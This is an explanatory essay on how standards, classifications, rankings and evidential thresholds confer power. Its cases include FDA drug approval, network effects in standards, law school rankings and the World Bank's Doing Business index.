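# Power Through Standards, Classification and Recognition, and How AI Could Concentrate It

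## What is power through standards, classification and recognition?

Governments, professional bodies and companies can shape what other people do by deciding which categories exist, how much proof is enough and who counts as officially accepted. For example, a company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must first convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it works and is acceptably safe. Companies plan years of research around the judgement they expect from the agency, even though it does not tell them which diseases to study or which molecules to try.

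The process starts with classification, the sorting of people or things into categories that carry consequences. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, an article is a drug if its seller intends it to diagnose, cure, treat or prevent disease. The same fish-oil capsule can therefore be sold as a dietary supplement or need years of clinical trials, depending on whether it is labelled as a treatment for heart disease. The maker of a drug must meet an evidential threshold, the amount or kind of proof that someone must supply before others accept a claim or act on it. Until 1962 a company had to show only that a new drug was safe. Since then it has also had to supply substantial evidence, from adequate and well-controlled studies, that the drug has the effects claimed on its label. Approval is an act of recognition, by which an accepted authority gives someone or something a status.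 The tablet stays the same, but its new status changes what a wholesaler may ship, what a company may advertise and, in practice, what an insurer will pay for.

The rules of proof are a standard, which is a shared specification or rule for measuring products, people or organisations. The FDA is a gatekeeper because others must obtain its judgement before they can proceed.

In *Reputation and Power*, a history of how the FDA came to regulate medicines, the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter attributes the agency's power mainly to its reputation for competence and vigilance. He divides that power into directive, gatekeeping and conceptual power, terms he explained in *Science and Politics at the FDA* (2010), an interview with Pharmaceutical Executive. Directive power is the ability to give companies orders, such as those on inspections and manufacturing. Gatekeeping power comes from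 the ability to veto a new drug, and much of it leaves no trace. A company may abandon a promising compound in Phase II, the middle stage of human testing, because its managers think the agency would reject it. The press rarely reports such a decision and the agency may never hear of it, but Carpenter still counts it as an exercise of the agency's power. Conceptual power is the ability to shape the vocabulary and methods of medicine. FDA officials established the three-phase sequence of clinical trials and the framework for bioequivalence (the test of whether a generic drug acts in the body as the original does), and regulators and scientists around the world adopted them.

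Few American agencies besides the FDA can keep a product off the market until they approve it. Henry Miller, who worked at the FDA for about 15 years, lists the others in *Drug Kingpin*, his critical review of Carpenter's book in Issues in Science and Technology. The Environmental Protection Agency licenses pesticides, and a branch of the Department of Agriculture oversees animal vaccines and genetically engineered plants. Most other goods can be sold without prior approval.

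### Power over others, and why it is wider than coercion

Power over others includes more than coercion, which means getting someone to act by force or the threat of a penalty. The usual starting point is the political scientist Robert Dahl's 1957 definition, that one party has power over another to the extent that it can get the other to do what the other would not otherwise do. Baldwin's *The Faces of Power Revisited* defends this definition against its critics. The definition doesn't require a penalty, so a company that pays for an extra trial because it expects the FDA to want one is under the agency's power in Dahl's sense, whatever its reasons for complying.

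Dahl also wanted claims about power to be tested. In the 1950s two sociologists, C. Wright Mills and Floyd Hunter, had described American society and an American city, respectively, as run by small elites. Dahl answered, as Lukes (2005) recounts in *Power*, that anyone who believed in a ruling elite had to say who belonged to it, collect important decisions on which it disagreed with other groups, and show that it regularly won. Dahl then studied urban renewal, schools and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut, and found that different people prevailed on different issues.

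Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz thought he had looked only where power was easiest to see. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, use the word "nondecision-making" for the practice of confining decisions to safe issues by working on a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. Someone who can keep a grievance off the agenda never has to win a vote on it. Standards do this as a matter of routine. American law asks whether a drug is safe and effective, and it asks neither whether the drug improves on what patients already take nor what it will cost. Each time a company applies, those two questions are off the table before the meeting starts. (Miller complains that the agency has quietly brought the comparison back, by demanding in some cases that a drug beat existing treatments. If he is right, officials have changed the agenda without a change in the statute.)

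The sociologist Steven Lukes argued that people have power when they win open conflicts, when they control the agenda, and, in a third dimension he added, when they shape what others want and believe so that no grievance forms. Carpenter's conceptual power comes close to this third dimension. If a patient would never take a medicine that had not been through clinical trials, generations of officials, doctors and teachers helped to form that preference.

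Such a patient may or may not be worse off. In 1974 Lukes defined power as always working against the interests of the person subject to it, but by 2005 he had abandoned that view. Baldwin reports that Lukes now accepts that power can benefit the person subject to it, as with seat belts, teaching and parenting, and treats domination as one kind of power among several. Baldwin would leave interests out of the definition altogether, since we can ask separately whether an exercise of power did anyone good. That approach is better for studying standards. Requiring proof of efficacy is plainly power over drug companies, and most patients are probably better off for it. If we defined power so that the benefit to patients cancelled the power over companies, we would overlook the power we need to study.

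The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's concept of symbolic power is close to Lukes's third dimension. Symbolic power is the power to impose the categories through which people see the social world, including themselves. It depends on misrecognition, which means that people mistake an arrangement somebody made for the natural order. Its most official form is the state's power to name people and give them titles.

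Michael Barnett and Raymond Duvall, who study international politics, classify power by whether it works through what parties do to one another or by making them the kinds of party they are, and by whether it works directly or at a distance. Together, these distinctions give four kinds of power. Compulsory power is one party's direct control of another, as when the FDA tells a factory to change a process. Institutional power works at a distance through rules and procedures, as when approval rules affect a laboratory that has never had contact with the agency. Structural power lies in positions that exist only in relation to each other, such as regulator and applicant, and in the different capacities that go with them. Productive power works through shared meanings that define what counts as a drug, a disease or evidence. Carpenter's gatekeeping power is mostly institutional, and his conceptual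 power is mostly productive.

There are so many kinds of power that the word can end up covering every social effect. Guzzini (1993) proposes reserving it for what agents do, whether individuals or groups, and using "governance" for effects that come from no particular agent. The distinction matters when holding somebody responsible. A committee that sets a threshold has power over applicants, but a convention that thousands of hospitals and journals drifted into may constrain people just as tightly, even though nobody chose it and nobody can repeal it by changing their mind.

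### When such power becomes concentrated

Gatekeepers range from those who hardly matter to those who can decide the future of a whole industry. Gatekeeping power becomes concentrated when few parties hold it, going without their approval is a serious disadvantage, and the people affected have only weak ways to challenge a judgement or the rule behind it.

The FDA is the only body that can approve a new drug for sale in the United States, and the American market is large enough that few companies can afford to skip it. Carpenter told Pharmaceutical Executive that this hold would loosen as drug markets elsewhere grew and companies could make a profit without American sales. The cost of going without a gatekeeper's approval can therefore fall even if the gatekeeper does nothing.

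Adding gatekeepers can be harder than it looks. Outside reviewers who apply a regulator's criteria and leave it the final decision shorten the wait for applicants, but the regulator remains the gatekeeper. Between 1992 and 1994 the FDA paid the Mitre Corporation, a non-profit technical consultancy, to review five supplements to drug applications and compared the results with its own analyses. By Miller's account, the two agreed in all five cases. Mitre took two to four months over a review and charged between $20,000 and $70,000, which Miller considers fast and cheap. Five supplements are weak evidence for a general conclusion.

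Some people can challenge the FDA's decisions more easily than others. A company can ask for a hearing on a refusal and then go to court. Congress can summon officials, and outside scientists scrutinize the data. Carpenter expected that in a data-rich world every decision would be second-guessed. Miller explains why patients are in a weaker position. A regulator can err by approving a harmful drug or by delaying a good one. Approving a harmful drug produces identifiable victims, news stories and congressional hearings, and it can end an official's career. Delaying a good drug usually produces no reaction, because the people it would have helped seldom learn that it existed and so are rarely able to contest the delay.

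Miller infers that the agency has grown far too cautious, and he points to longer trials and rising development costs. The asymmetry he describes is real, but it doesn't prove his conclusion, because officials could lean towards refusal and still set the bar too low for some drugs and about right for others. Trials could also be longer and more expensive because they target harder diseases. Carpenter cites the agency's flexibility over HIV and cancer drugs, and believes its power has declined since the late 1990s, while Miller believes it has grown.

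Many useful standards, such as A4 paper, meet none of the three conditions. A printer manufacturer needs nobody's permission to build for A4, a stationer can cut another size for customers who want one, and no career depends on a ruling about it. People use A4 because others do, and that effect can be strong without giving anyone a veto.

Meeting one or two of the conditions is not enough either. Guinness World Records has no serious rival as a certifier of record attempts, but a juggler can have a full career without its certification. In many places a single authority runs the driving test, and life without a licence is hard, but the criteria are public and a candidate who fails can retake it.

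A gatekeeper's power can be concentrated without being harmful. Carpenter hypothesizes that the FDA's testing requirements have made the country's medicines market more trustworthy as well as safer, and honest companies benefit a good deal from a trustworthy market. But concentration makes a gatekeeper's mistakes more serious, because the people harmed by them have nowhere else to go and little chance of getting them corrected.

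### The backstop of force

A sceptic may object that all of this is indirect coercion. On this view, companies defer to the FDA's judgement because the government can force them to. Federal marshals can seize an unapproved drug under a court's warrant, and the people who ship it can face fines or prison.

Bachrach and Baratz provide a way to take the objection apart. They imagine a sentry who levels his gun at a man in uniform and orders him to halt. If the man halts because he does not want to die, the sentry has exercised power, which in their usage always involves a threatened sanction. If he rushes the gate and the sentry shoots him, the sentry has used force, and his power has failed, since the man did not comply. But the man may halt because he is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries. Then the gun is irrelevant, and he would have stopped for an unarmed sentry too. Bachrach and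 Baratz call agreement of this sort authority. (Coercion, in the wider sense given earlier, takes in both the threat and the shot.)

Drug companies obey for the same mixture of reasons. One research director runs a controlled trial because of a fear of the consequences of not running one, while a colleague runs one because she would not trust a drug without it. An outsider who sees only the finished trial cannot tell which reason led to it. This is a reason to doubt both the sceptic's assumption that companies obey only because of the threat and the opposite assumption that the threat has no effect.

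A better argument for treating the power to set standards as distinct from the force behind it is that the standards can change while the force stays the same. Federal officers could seize unlawful medicines long before 1962. That year, Congress changed the proof that a company had to provide, but the marshals and courts that enforced the law stayed the same. The FDA then reviewed drugs that had come onto the market since 1938 and removed many that could not meet the new test. The threat of seizure explains why companies cannot bypass the agency, but it does not explain why the agency asks for one kind of evidence rather than another, and much of what a company spends its money on follows from that choice.

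The FDA's judgement also influences decisions that the agency has no legal power to control. American doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug for a use that the FDA has never approved, but hospitals and insurers still consult the label. Foreign regulators are not subject to American courts, yet they have copied the agency's decisions, structures and procedures, sometimes quietly, as Carpenter told Pharmaceutical Executive. A method that spread by example thus came to be enforced by the governments of dozens of countries.

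A backstop of force is the coercion, usually a state's, that stands behind a standard or a status, even if it is never used. It exists when officials can stop, fine or imprison someone for ignoring the judgement. If the only consequence is that other people decline to buy, hire, lend or cite, there is no backstop. Michelin stars and university league tables have none, since a restaurant without a star can still open and a university near the bottom of a table can still teach.

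A voluntary standard can become law without any change to its text. A private association writes the National Electrical Code in the United States, and the code is advice until a state or city adopts it as law.

Courts enforce contracts and property everywhere, so the Michelin guide has some force behind it. A court would stop a restaurant from advertising a star it had not won, but it would not punish a chef for dismissing the inspectors' judgment and cooking as before.

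People can have less protection when the body judging them has no power to use force. A state that can seize a product must normally publish rules, give reasons and answer to judges in exchange for that power. Carpenter remarked that the FDA's apparent stubbornness often comes from officials' worry about the legal limits on them. A private body that cannot use force, but whose approval everyone needs, may not have to give a rejected applicant any explanation.

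### Can anyone test for power that nobody sees?

Lukes argues that power can be most effective when it is least observable. Dahl's followers objected early on that no observation could count against this theory. If the absence of conflict may be a sign of power, a peaceful town confirms the theory as well as a riotous one.

According to Lukes, Bachrach and Baratz came to accept that a researcher must find some conflict, open or covert, before claiming agenda control, and must otherwise treat a consensus as genuine. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) still judged their approach no help to empirical work, and criticized it for failing to distinguish covert control by particular people from the general bias of a system. The empirical difficulty persists. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) applies Lukes's three dimensions to governments and companies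 that use artificial intelligence. It grants that researchers may be able to track corporate spending or anticompetitive practices, but finds influence over people's identities and preferences hard to capture.

Researchers can find some evidence about why something did not happen by studying a similar place where it did. In a 1971 book that Lukes relied on, Matthew Crenson asked why Gary, a steel town in Indiana, did not act against its air pollution until 1962, when neighbouring East Chicago had acted in 1949. He argued that U.S. Steel dominated Gary and that its reputation for power kept the issue from coming up, though the company said almost nothing about it.

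Baldwin objects that Lukes's use of the study assumes there was no trade-off between clean air and jobs. If steelworkers weighed the smoke against their wages and chose the wages, their silence was their own decision, and hidden control over their wishes isn't needed to explain it. The company's control over their wages would still have been a form of power, though a much plainer one.

James Scott, who studied peasants, slaves and other subordinate groups, argued that dominated people usually see their situation clearly but hide that they do. They act deferentially in front of landlords and masters, and the record of this behavior, which Scott calls the public transcript, is most of the evidence historians have. In the slave quarters or the tavern they keep a hidden transcript, where, as *Analyzing peasant consciousness* (2009) summarizes Scott, one may expect laughter, lampoons and bitter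 criticism. Scott distinguishes two versions of the claim that subordinates are deceived. In the thick version, they believe in the values that justify their subordination. In the thin version, they only think the arrangement is natural and inevitable, and so resign themselves to it. He disputes both and sees near-universal resistance behind apparent consent.

Lukes treats this as the most serious rival to his own view. He accepts the evidence but argues that covert resistance is unlikely ever to be the whole explanation. People may resist in secret, get something in return for complying, and fail to imagine an alternative, all at the same time. He cites Indian widows who had come to see themselves as society saw them, defined only by their relation to men, although he grants that people never fully absorb a demeaning picture of themselves. He also suspects, reasonably, that Scott's choice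 of cases favours Scott's conclusion. People living under slavery, serfdom or colonial rule, or in prison camps, know who their masters are and feel the coercion daily, so it would be surprising if they failed to notice it. These cases are weak evidence about whether people notice power exercised through a form, a category or a pass mark.

Most of the power described here can be studied without settling that argument. Drug companies, job applicants and examination candidates know that somebody is judging them, and a company that flatters the FDA in public and curses it in private fits Scott's account better than Lukes's. The consequences go unseen, such as a compound dropped halfway through testing or an application that nobody files. These can count as effects of power even if everyone involved understands their own interests. A researcher can look for them by comparing what people attempt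 under different rules, much as Crenson studied Gary's lack of a smoke law. It is harder to show that a standard has changed what people want. That requires an account of what they would have wanted otherwise, and Lukes concedes that defensible accounts of people's real interests give different answers.

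## How do standards and categories steer people whom nobody orders?

A standard can change what people do without changing what they want, because it changes how useful their alternatives are. A writer may prefer one file format, but if all her editors and colleagues use another, she will struggle to share her work. She will probably switch, even though nobody has told her to or would punish her for refusing.

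### Network power

In *Network Power*, the legal and political theorist David Singh Grewal (2008) observes that a coordinating standard, such as a language or a technical protocol, becomes more valuable as more people use it. As people adopt one standard, the others lose users until they are hardly worth choosing. Grewal calls the resulting pressure to join the dominant standard network power. Everyone who joins consents to it, but most had no say over which standard came to dominate.

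He illustrates the pull of shared expectations with an informal survey by the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people where in New York they would go to meet a friend if the two had not agreed on a place. A large majority named the information booth in Grand Central Station, and more than half said they would go at noon. The booth is a good place to meet mainly because people expect one another there, so someone who prefers to wait in a corner of Central Park will wait alone.

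Grewal distinguishes intrinsic reasons for adopting a standard, which concern its own qualities, from extrinsic reasons, which concern who else uses it. Most people who learn English as a foreign language do so for extrinsic reasons. He suggests that English may be reaching a "threshold of inevitability", beyond which a standard no longer depends on the country or company that first spread it. More of the next generation will learn English from non-native speakers than from native ones, and they will use it largely with one another. He speculates that Indian and Chinese engineers would still speak English together even if the United States vanished.

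A member of Grewal's audience objected that people usually add English to the languages they already speak. A Frenchman, for example, can speak Breton to his mother, French at the office and English in Berlin. Grewal replied that somebody had paid for this man to learn two extra languages well. A Brazilian whose Yanomamö parents have ended up in a shantytown needs Portuguese immediately, may lose Yanomamö, and may never have the chance to learn English. Whether a dominant standard drives out the others therefore depends partly on how much it costs to use more than one, and on who pays for it.

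Guzzini (2009), reviewing Grewal's *Network Power*, writes that people join such networks "by choice but not necessarily voluntarily". Choosing the only workable option reveals little about what someone would have preferred. Guzzini had earlier proposed reserving the word "power" for what agents do. In those terms, the hold English has on people is closer to what he calls governance, because nobody owns the language. Microsoft, however, controls Word, and Grewal points out that a company in that position has a great deal of power over its users, even if it never sought that power and every user joined freely.

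### A worked example

Suppose that people choose between two incompatible standards, A and B. Each is worth its quality plus 10 times the share of people who use it. A has a quality of 4 and B has a quality of 6. If *s* is the share using A and everyone else uses B, then:

Value of A = 4 + 10*s*

Value of B = 6 + 10(1 − *s*) = 16 − 10*s*

A and B are each worth 10 when *s* is 0.6. Once more than 60% of people use A, everyone is better off choosing it, even those who know B is the better design. At 70%, A is worth 11 and B is worth 9, so more people move to A and the gap grows. When everyone uses A, each person gets 14, but each would have got 16 if they had all chosen B.

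A user who now switches to B by herself gets its quality of 6 and no network, which is 8 less than she had with A. A's owner can therefore charge her up to 8 before she gains by leaving. At that price her net value is 6. She would have 16 if everyone used B for free, but she cannot bring that about alone.

Leaving as a group is difficult too. Suppose A is free and its users start switching together. When 40% have switched, both standards are worth 10, which is 4 less than everyone had at the start. The remaining users now have a reason to follow, but those who switched don't get back to 14 until 80% have done so. If half the population switched together, they would have to accept a loss and trust the other half to follow.

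Grewal thinks people need organized politics to resist a standard they judge abusive, because the standard prevails through decisions that people make one at a time. A community therefore has to decide together, preferably early. Hebrew, for example, returned to everyday speech because a group committed to learning it. National governments can also regulate a company such as Microsoft, but few authorities can regulate a language or a norm that spreads across borders.

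The owner's position becomes less secure as the charge rises. For each unit added to the charge, A needs another five percentage points of the population to keep its users. It needs 80% at a charge of 4 and everyone at the maximum of 8. Because even a small group leaving together would start a collapse at the maximum, a cautious owner would charge less.

Compatibility weakens A's owner further. If a converter let a lone user of B get 7 of the 10 points that A's network provides, B would be worth 13 to her, and A's owner could charge only 1. The example also assumes that everybody values the whole network equally. Real users often care most about a few colleagues or relatives, which helps a minority standard survive inside a close-knit group.

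### What an open standard can and cannot prevent

Only an owner can collect that charge, and many standards have no owner. In *The Anti-Capitalist Case for Standards*, Pomerantz and Griffey describe formal standards organizations as a rare part of the economy that runs on open collaboration. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which oversees voluntary standards in the United States, forbids domination by any single interest and undue financial barriers to taking part. It also asks for a balance of interests, and its committees aim for consensus instead of a majority vote.

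Griffey, one of the article's two authors, works for a standards organization, and the article relies on ANSI's rules more than on records of who attended or prevailed. It concedes that some standards became dominant outside the formal process. Adobe used its early strength in desktop publishing to spread PDF, and a consortium of hardware and telecoms companies spread USB. These are large exceptions, since both are among the most widely used standards in computing.

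Internet engineers wrote open standards partly to keep a few parties from gaining control. Mark Nottingham's *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* argues that such standards may be necessary for this purpose but are not sufficient. It appeared in 2023 as RFC 9518, part of the series in which the Internet's technical bodies publish their work, but it gives his own view and does not claim consensus among his colleagues. He uses "centralization" to mean that one party or a small group can exclusively observe, capture, control or extract rent from some function of the Internet.

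Email is his clearest example. The standards let anyone run a mail server and exchange messages with every other server. But the fight against spam has made running one laborious, so many people leave the job to large providers. If a large provider decides that a small one's messages are unwanted, the small one has little recourse. Email users can change provider and still write to everybody, so they avoid the trap in the worked example. Control is instead concentrated among the operators of spam filters, who each set their own rules.

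Another weakness of standards is that, as Nottingham remarks, there are no "standards police" to enforce them. Engineers designed a chat protocol called XMPP so that people on different services could talk to each other, but many of the largest services that adopted it kept their users from doing so. Commercial social networks similarly did not use ActivityStreams, a shared format for social posts, to connect with one another.

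In the Internet Society's *What Can Internet Standards Do About Centralization?*, Nottingham recalls that he started the project believing standards could make a difference, but concluded that a standards document has no power if nobody implements it. This fits Grewal's account. The network effects that make a dominant standard hard to leave also make a new one hard to start, whatever its merits. Nottingham therefore wants engineers to make switching easier, but he sees more promise in laws that require services to work together, such as the European Union's Digital Markets Act.

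### How voluntary standards become binding

Governments often give force to voluntary standards. American states do this by copying the National Electrical Code into law. European law instead sets broad safety requirements for many products and leaves the details to standards organizations. Once the European Commission has published a reference to one of these "harmonised standards", authorities presume that a product meeting it satisfies the corresponding legal requirements. A manufacturer may ignore the standard, but then it has to prove by other means that its product is safe, and most of the pressure to comply comes from that burden of proof.

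A World Trade Organization agreement requires member governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a regulation's purpose. A standards committee can therefore influence the law of a country that sent no experts to its meetings.

Private contracts have a similar effect. A carmaker may refuse to buy from suppliers without a quality management certificate, and those suppliers may ask the same of their own suppliers. For a small workshop three steps down the chain, the standard is then in effect compulsory, even though no law requires it.

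Public purchasing can challenge a dominant standard as well as entrench one. In 2005 Massachusetts decided that its agencies would save documents in OpenDocument, an open format that Microsoft Office did not then support. Within months Microsoft submitted its own new format, Office Open XML, to a standards organization. Massachusetts accepted that format too in 2007, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) approved it in 2008. Pressure from one large buyer probably helped bring Microsoft into the standards process, but the company gained official recognition for its own format.

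When a standard has legal effects, people may have to pay to read the rules that govern them. Two non-profit groups asked the European Commission for free access to four harmonised standards, three of them on toy safety, and the Commission refused. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that such standards form part of EU law and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

It therefore matters who takes part when a committee writes a standard. A company whose existing practice becomes the rule has little to change, while its competitors may have to redesign products or retrain staff. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli used surveys of firms in several countries and industries to find out who influences international rules. They examined product standards, written by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission,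 and financial reporting standards, written by the International Accounting Standards Board.

In surveys, European firms reported more influence over product standards than American firms did. Büthe and Mattli attribute this to domestic institutions. European countries generally have one national body that tells companies about proposals in good time and then presents a single position abroad. The United States has many competing standards organizations and struggles to do either. In financial reporting, where the United States had the more unified system, American firms reported more influence. Firms can misjudge their own influence, but neither a national tendency to overstate it nor the size of the American market would explain why the advantage reverses between the two fields.

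Companies from any country can have an advantage over everyone else in setting standards. In Social Europe's *Democracy must set the standard* (2024), Claes-Mikael Ståhl of the European Trade Union Confederation complains that companies pay to take part in standards bodies and often outvote the unions. He was objecting to ISO's plans for standards on artificial intelligence and surveillance at work, matters he thought employers and workers should negotiate. His confederation sponsored the article, so it presents one side's view. But Nottingham, writing as an engineer, grants that the cost of taking part in the Internet's main standards body favours larger companies.

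The defence of standards as open cooperation is most convincing for products such as screw threads. Manufacturers mainly need a common size, any of them can make it, and few people care which size won once the change is over. The defence is weaker for the monitoring of employees, where employers and employees want different rules and one side can afford to send more delegates. Grewal's theory fits languages and proprietary file formats, since a person who abandons one while everyone else keeps using it loses most of its value. Email and chat fit Nottingham's account better, because companies gained control over services built on standards that anyone could use.

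### Categories that disappear from view

Categories also influence decisions, often long after the people who created them have left. The sociologists Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star describe a classification system as a set of boxes that people put things in so that further work can be done. Ideally, the boxes would follow one consistent principle, not overlap and cover everything. Real systems fall short of this and usually include an "other" box, whose contents users can't easily tell apart.

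Bowker and Star were most interested in what happens when an organization builds its categories into forms, software and budgets. People then stop noticing that anyone chose them. A doctor certifying an old man's death during a heatwave may write down heart failure. Under the international rules for coding deaths, statisticians select one underlying cause, so they count this as a heart death and leave out the role of heat. To find the missing heat deaths, they have to compare total deaths with those in an ordinary week. A city council that looks only at the table of causes will see a need for cardiac clinics and may overlook the need for somewhere cool to sit, even if no official decided that heat was unimportant.

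They recommend keeping a record of who made a classification and what they disagreed about, so that later users can reopen it. Without such a record, they argue, the public loses its say by default. But they do not think more visibility is always better. When nursing researchers drew up a detailed list of the tasks nurses perform, it gave hospitals a way to recognize and pay for work they had overlooked, but it also gave managers a way to monitor that work.

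The philosopher Ian Hacking added that people differ from most other things we classify, such as quarks, because they can learn of the category and react to it. A person who receives a psychiatric diagnosis may read about it, meet others who have it, and as a result reinterpret her past and change her behavior. Experts then find that their description no longer fits and revise it. Hacking called this a looping effect.

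Hacking's main case was multiple personality. The diagnosis was rare in the early 1970s, but within about twenty years North American clinicians had given it to thousands of patients. The symptoms also changed, from typically two or three personalities in earlier patients to often more than a dozen in later ones. Hacking argued that the diagnosis, the therapists, the support groups and the television programmes had together offered unhappy people a new way to be. His history makes this plausible, though it cannot show how many of the new patients would have had the same symptoms under another name. Many clinicians believed they were recognizing a disorder their predecessors had missed.

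People can also challenge those who classify them, using the category itself to make demands that its creators never expected. American psychiatrists listed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. Gay activists, organizing under a label that doctors had helped define, disrupted the profession's meetings and pressed it to remove the diagnosis. Some psychiatrists were also urging its removal.

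### Law schools and their ranking

A published ranking sorts organizations by a common measure, so outsiders can see at a glance where each one stands. In *Rankings and Reactivity*, Espeland and Sauder (2007) studied how American law schools responded to the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*'s ranking, relying mainly on interviews with deans, other administrators and professors. They use "reactivity" to mean that people change their behaviour in response to being measured.

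They identify two mechanisms. The first is the self-fulfilling prophecy. A small and perhaps meaningless difference in rank leads better-qualified applicants to choose the higher-ranked school, which makes the difference real. The magazine also asked academics and lawyers to rate the reputations of schools across the country. Few of them knew much about most of the schools, so they could fall back on earlier rankings, which then helped determine the new ones. The second mechanism is commensuration, which converts different qualities into amounts on a single scale. In the ranking, a school that trains local lawyers from poor families and a school that trains future judges differ only in their position.

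Schools moved scholarship money towards applicants with high test scores, because those scores counted in the ranking. They also spent more on brochures to impress the people who filled in the reputation survey. Careers staff spent more time tracking down graduates to record their jobs. Some schools gamed the formula by placing students with lower scores in part-time programmes that the magazine left out of its calculation, or by giving their own unemployed graduates temporary work.

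Interviews like these cannot measure how much of the overall change the ranking caused, because there was no comparable group of unranked law schools. Competition for students and rising tuition also played a part. The gaming is better evidence of the ranking's influence than the general trend is, because there is little educational reason to move a student to the part-time programme over her test score, while the ranking formula readily explains it.

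A law school could not escape the rankings by declining to take part, because U.S. News could rank it anyway. Refusing was easiest for the schools with the least to fear. Yale, then ranked first, and Harvard stopped supplying data in November 2022, and dozens of schools followed. U.S. News kept ranking them from public data, but it changed its formula and reduced the weight of the reputation surveys.

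### Governments and the Doing Business index

Many governments reacted to a ranking in ways similar to law schools, despite having much more power. The World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index ranked countries by how quick and cheap their rules made it to start and run a company. The Bank had no mandate to decide how countries should regulate business, and it attached no penalty to a low rank. Doshi, Kelley and Simmons argue in *The Power of Ranking* (2019) that the index still changed regulation around the world, because governments expected investors, voters and other governments to see the ranking.

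By 2015 more than 50 countries had committees that used the index to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014 these countries made an average of 2.7 reforms a year and rose 11 places, while the others made 1.2 and fell 13. Countries with committees also gained about 1.03 places per reform, compared with 0.55 for the others. Governments that set up committees were probably already keen on reform, so the committees may not explain the higher number of reforms. The larger gain per reform is better evidence of their influence, because it suggests that they picked the changes that the index rewarded.

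Doshi and colleagues then tested whether reform sped up after 2006, the year from which they date the full ranking. They measured the minimum capital, cost, number of procedures and number of days required to start a business. All four fell faster after the ranking began. After they allowed for existing trends, only two effects remained, immediate falls of about 5% in cost and 2% in procedures, and the statistical evidence for both was weak. The Bank had introduced its data, reports and partial lists over several years, which would make any sudden effect harder to detect. Even so, these figures support a modest influence at most.

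The clearest causal evidence comes from an experiment with 150 American investment professionals. All read the same four economic facts about an unnamed emerging market, which the researchers had based on India. One group read nothing else, a second also read that the country ranked 30th for ease of doing business, and a third that it ranked 130th. Everyone then rated, on a seven-point scale, how likely they were to recommend investing there.

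Investors who saw the rank of 30 scored the country 1.1 points higher than those who saw 130. Most of the gap came from the bad rank, which lowered the score by about one point compared with no rank. That effect shrank to 0.6 points and became statistically weak when the analysis controlled for the investors' backgrounds. The good rank had no detectable benefit. The participants had little other information, so they probably gave the rank more attention than they would at work, and Doshi and colleagues do not claim to have measured real investment. Still, the results give finance ministers some reason to fear a low rank.

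India shows how a government could act on that fear. Narendra Modi promised to raise the country's rank from 130th to 50th, and later to 30th. His officials drew up proposals that closely followed the Bank's indicators and cut the time to register a business from 27 days to one. The central government also scored India's states on a 98-point plan, and ministers used the results to praise allies and embarrass opponents. When India rose 30 places, Modi devoted a major speech to it. His rival Rahul Gandhi said the government listened to foreigners and should ask Indians whether business had become easier. Doshi and colleagues think Modi would have pursued reform anyway, but that the index influenced which reforms he chose.

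Gandhi's question was fair. The index measured formal rules. Doshi and colleagues cite research that compared it with the Bank's own surveys of firms and found that companies in some countries with poor scores for construction permits got permits faster than companies in countries with better scores. Trade unions objected that the index rewarded weak protection for workers, and the Bank eventually removed the labour measures. In 2018 the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, left after publicly questioning the integrity of the rankings.

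A government that disliked its Doing Business ranking could point to a rival index, but the rivals got less media coverage, and some were less independent than they looked. Doshi and colleagues counted online media mentions of eight comparable indexes from 2010 to 2017 and found that 65% were of Doing Business. The World Bank's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* lists three of the other seven among the indexes that used Doing Business data. Some money was also at stake, because the Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, used parts of Doing Business when it awarded grants.

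Governments also had an incentive to influence their scores, and Indian officials lobbied the Bank's staff for a better one. In August 2020 the Bank suspended the report after finding irregular changes to its data. Its review found that the changes affected China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. China should have ranked 85th in the 2018 edition, not 78th. The Bank abolished the report in September 2021, when it released an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. The investigators concluded that staff had altered China's figures under pressure from the Bank's leaders, who were then seeking more capital from member governments. Kristalina Georgieva, a former chief executive of the Bank whom the investigation criticized, rejected its findings about her.

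The known irregularities involve too few countries to overturn the statistical results, and they don't affect the experiment. But they do suggest that large governments could improve their rank in a way that small ones couldn't. Malawi, for example, asked the Bank early on how it could rise in the ranking, but it had little to offer except changes to its own rules.

In 2005, World Bank staff recommended giving each country a single Doing Business rank because politicians and journalists would understand it easily, which would create pressure to reform. The replacement for Doing Business, Business Ready, first appeared in 2024 and gives each country separate scores but no overall rank. If governments now pay less attention, that will be evidence that the rank influenced them more than the information behind it.

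## How does the level of proof required decide an outcome?

Two regulators can read the same studies of a pesticide, agree that there is a 30% chance it causes cancer, and reach opposite decisions. One bans it because 30% is too high, while the other leaves it on sale because nobody has proved that it does harm. They disagree about how much proof a ban requires, and the right level depends on whether it is worse to ban a safe pesticide or to allow a harmful one.

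### The threshold and the costs behind it

To compare the two mistakes, let *F* be the cost of a needless restriction, *M* the cost of a missed harm, and *p* the probability that the product is harmful. Then:

Expected cost of restricting = (1 − *p*) × *F*

Expected cost of leaving it alone = *p* × *M*

Restricting is the better choice when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to:

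*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed harm is nine times as bad as a needless restriction, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, and the regulator who bans the pesticide at a 30% probability of harm is right. A regulator who demands 95% certainty is acting as if a needless ban (*F*) were 19 times as bad as a missed cause of cancer (*M*). Few officials would defend that ratio in public, but whoever sets the threshold also sets the ratio, and can do so without mentioning it.

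Criminal lawyers are unusually open about how they weigh convicting the innocent against acquitting the guilty. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. His ratio gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 91%, in the formula.

Needless restrictions and missed harms often affect different people. Even if both read the evidence correctly, a manufacturer that bears all of *F* and none of *M* would want a threshold of 100%, while a neighbour who bears only *M* would want one close to zero.

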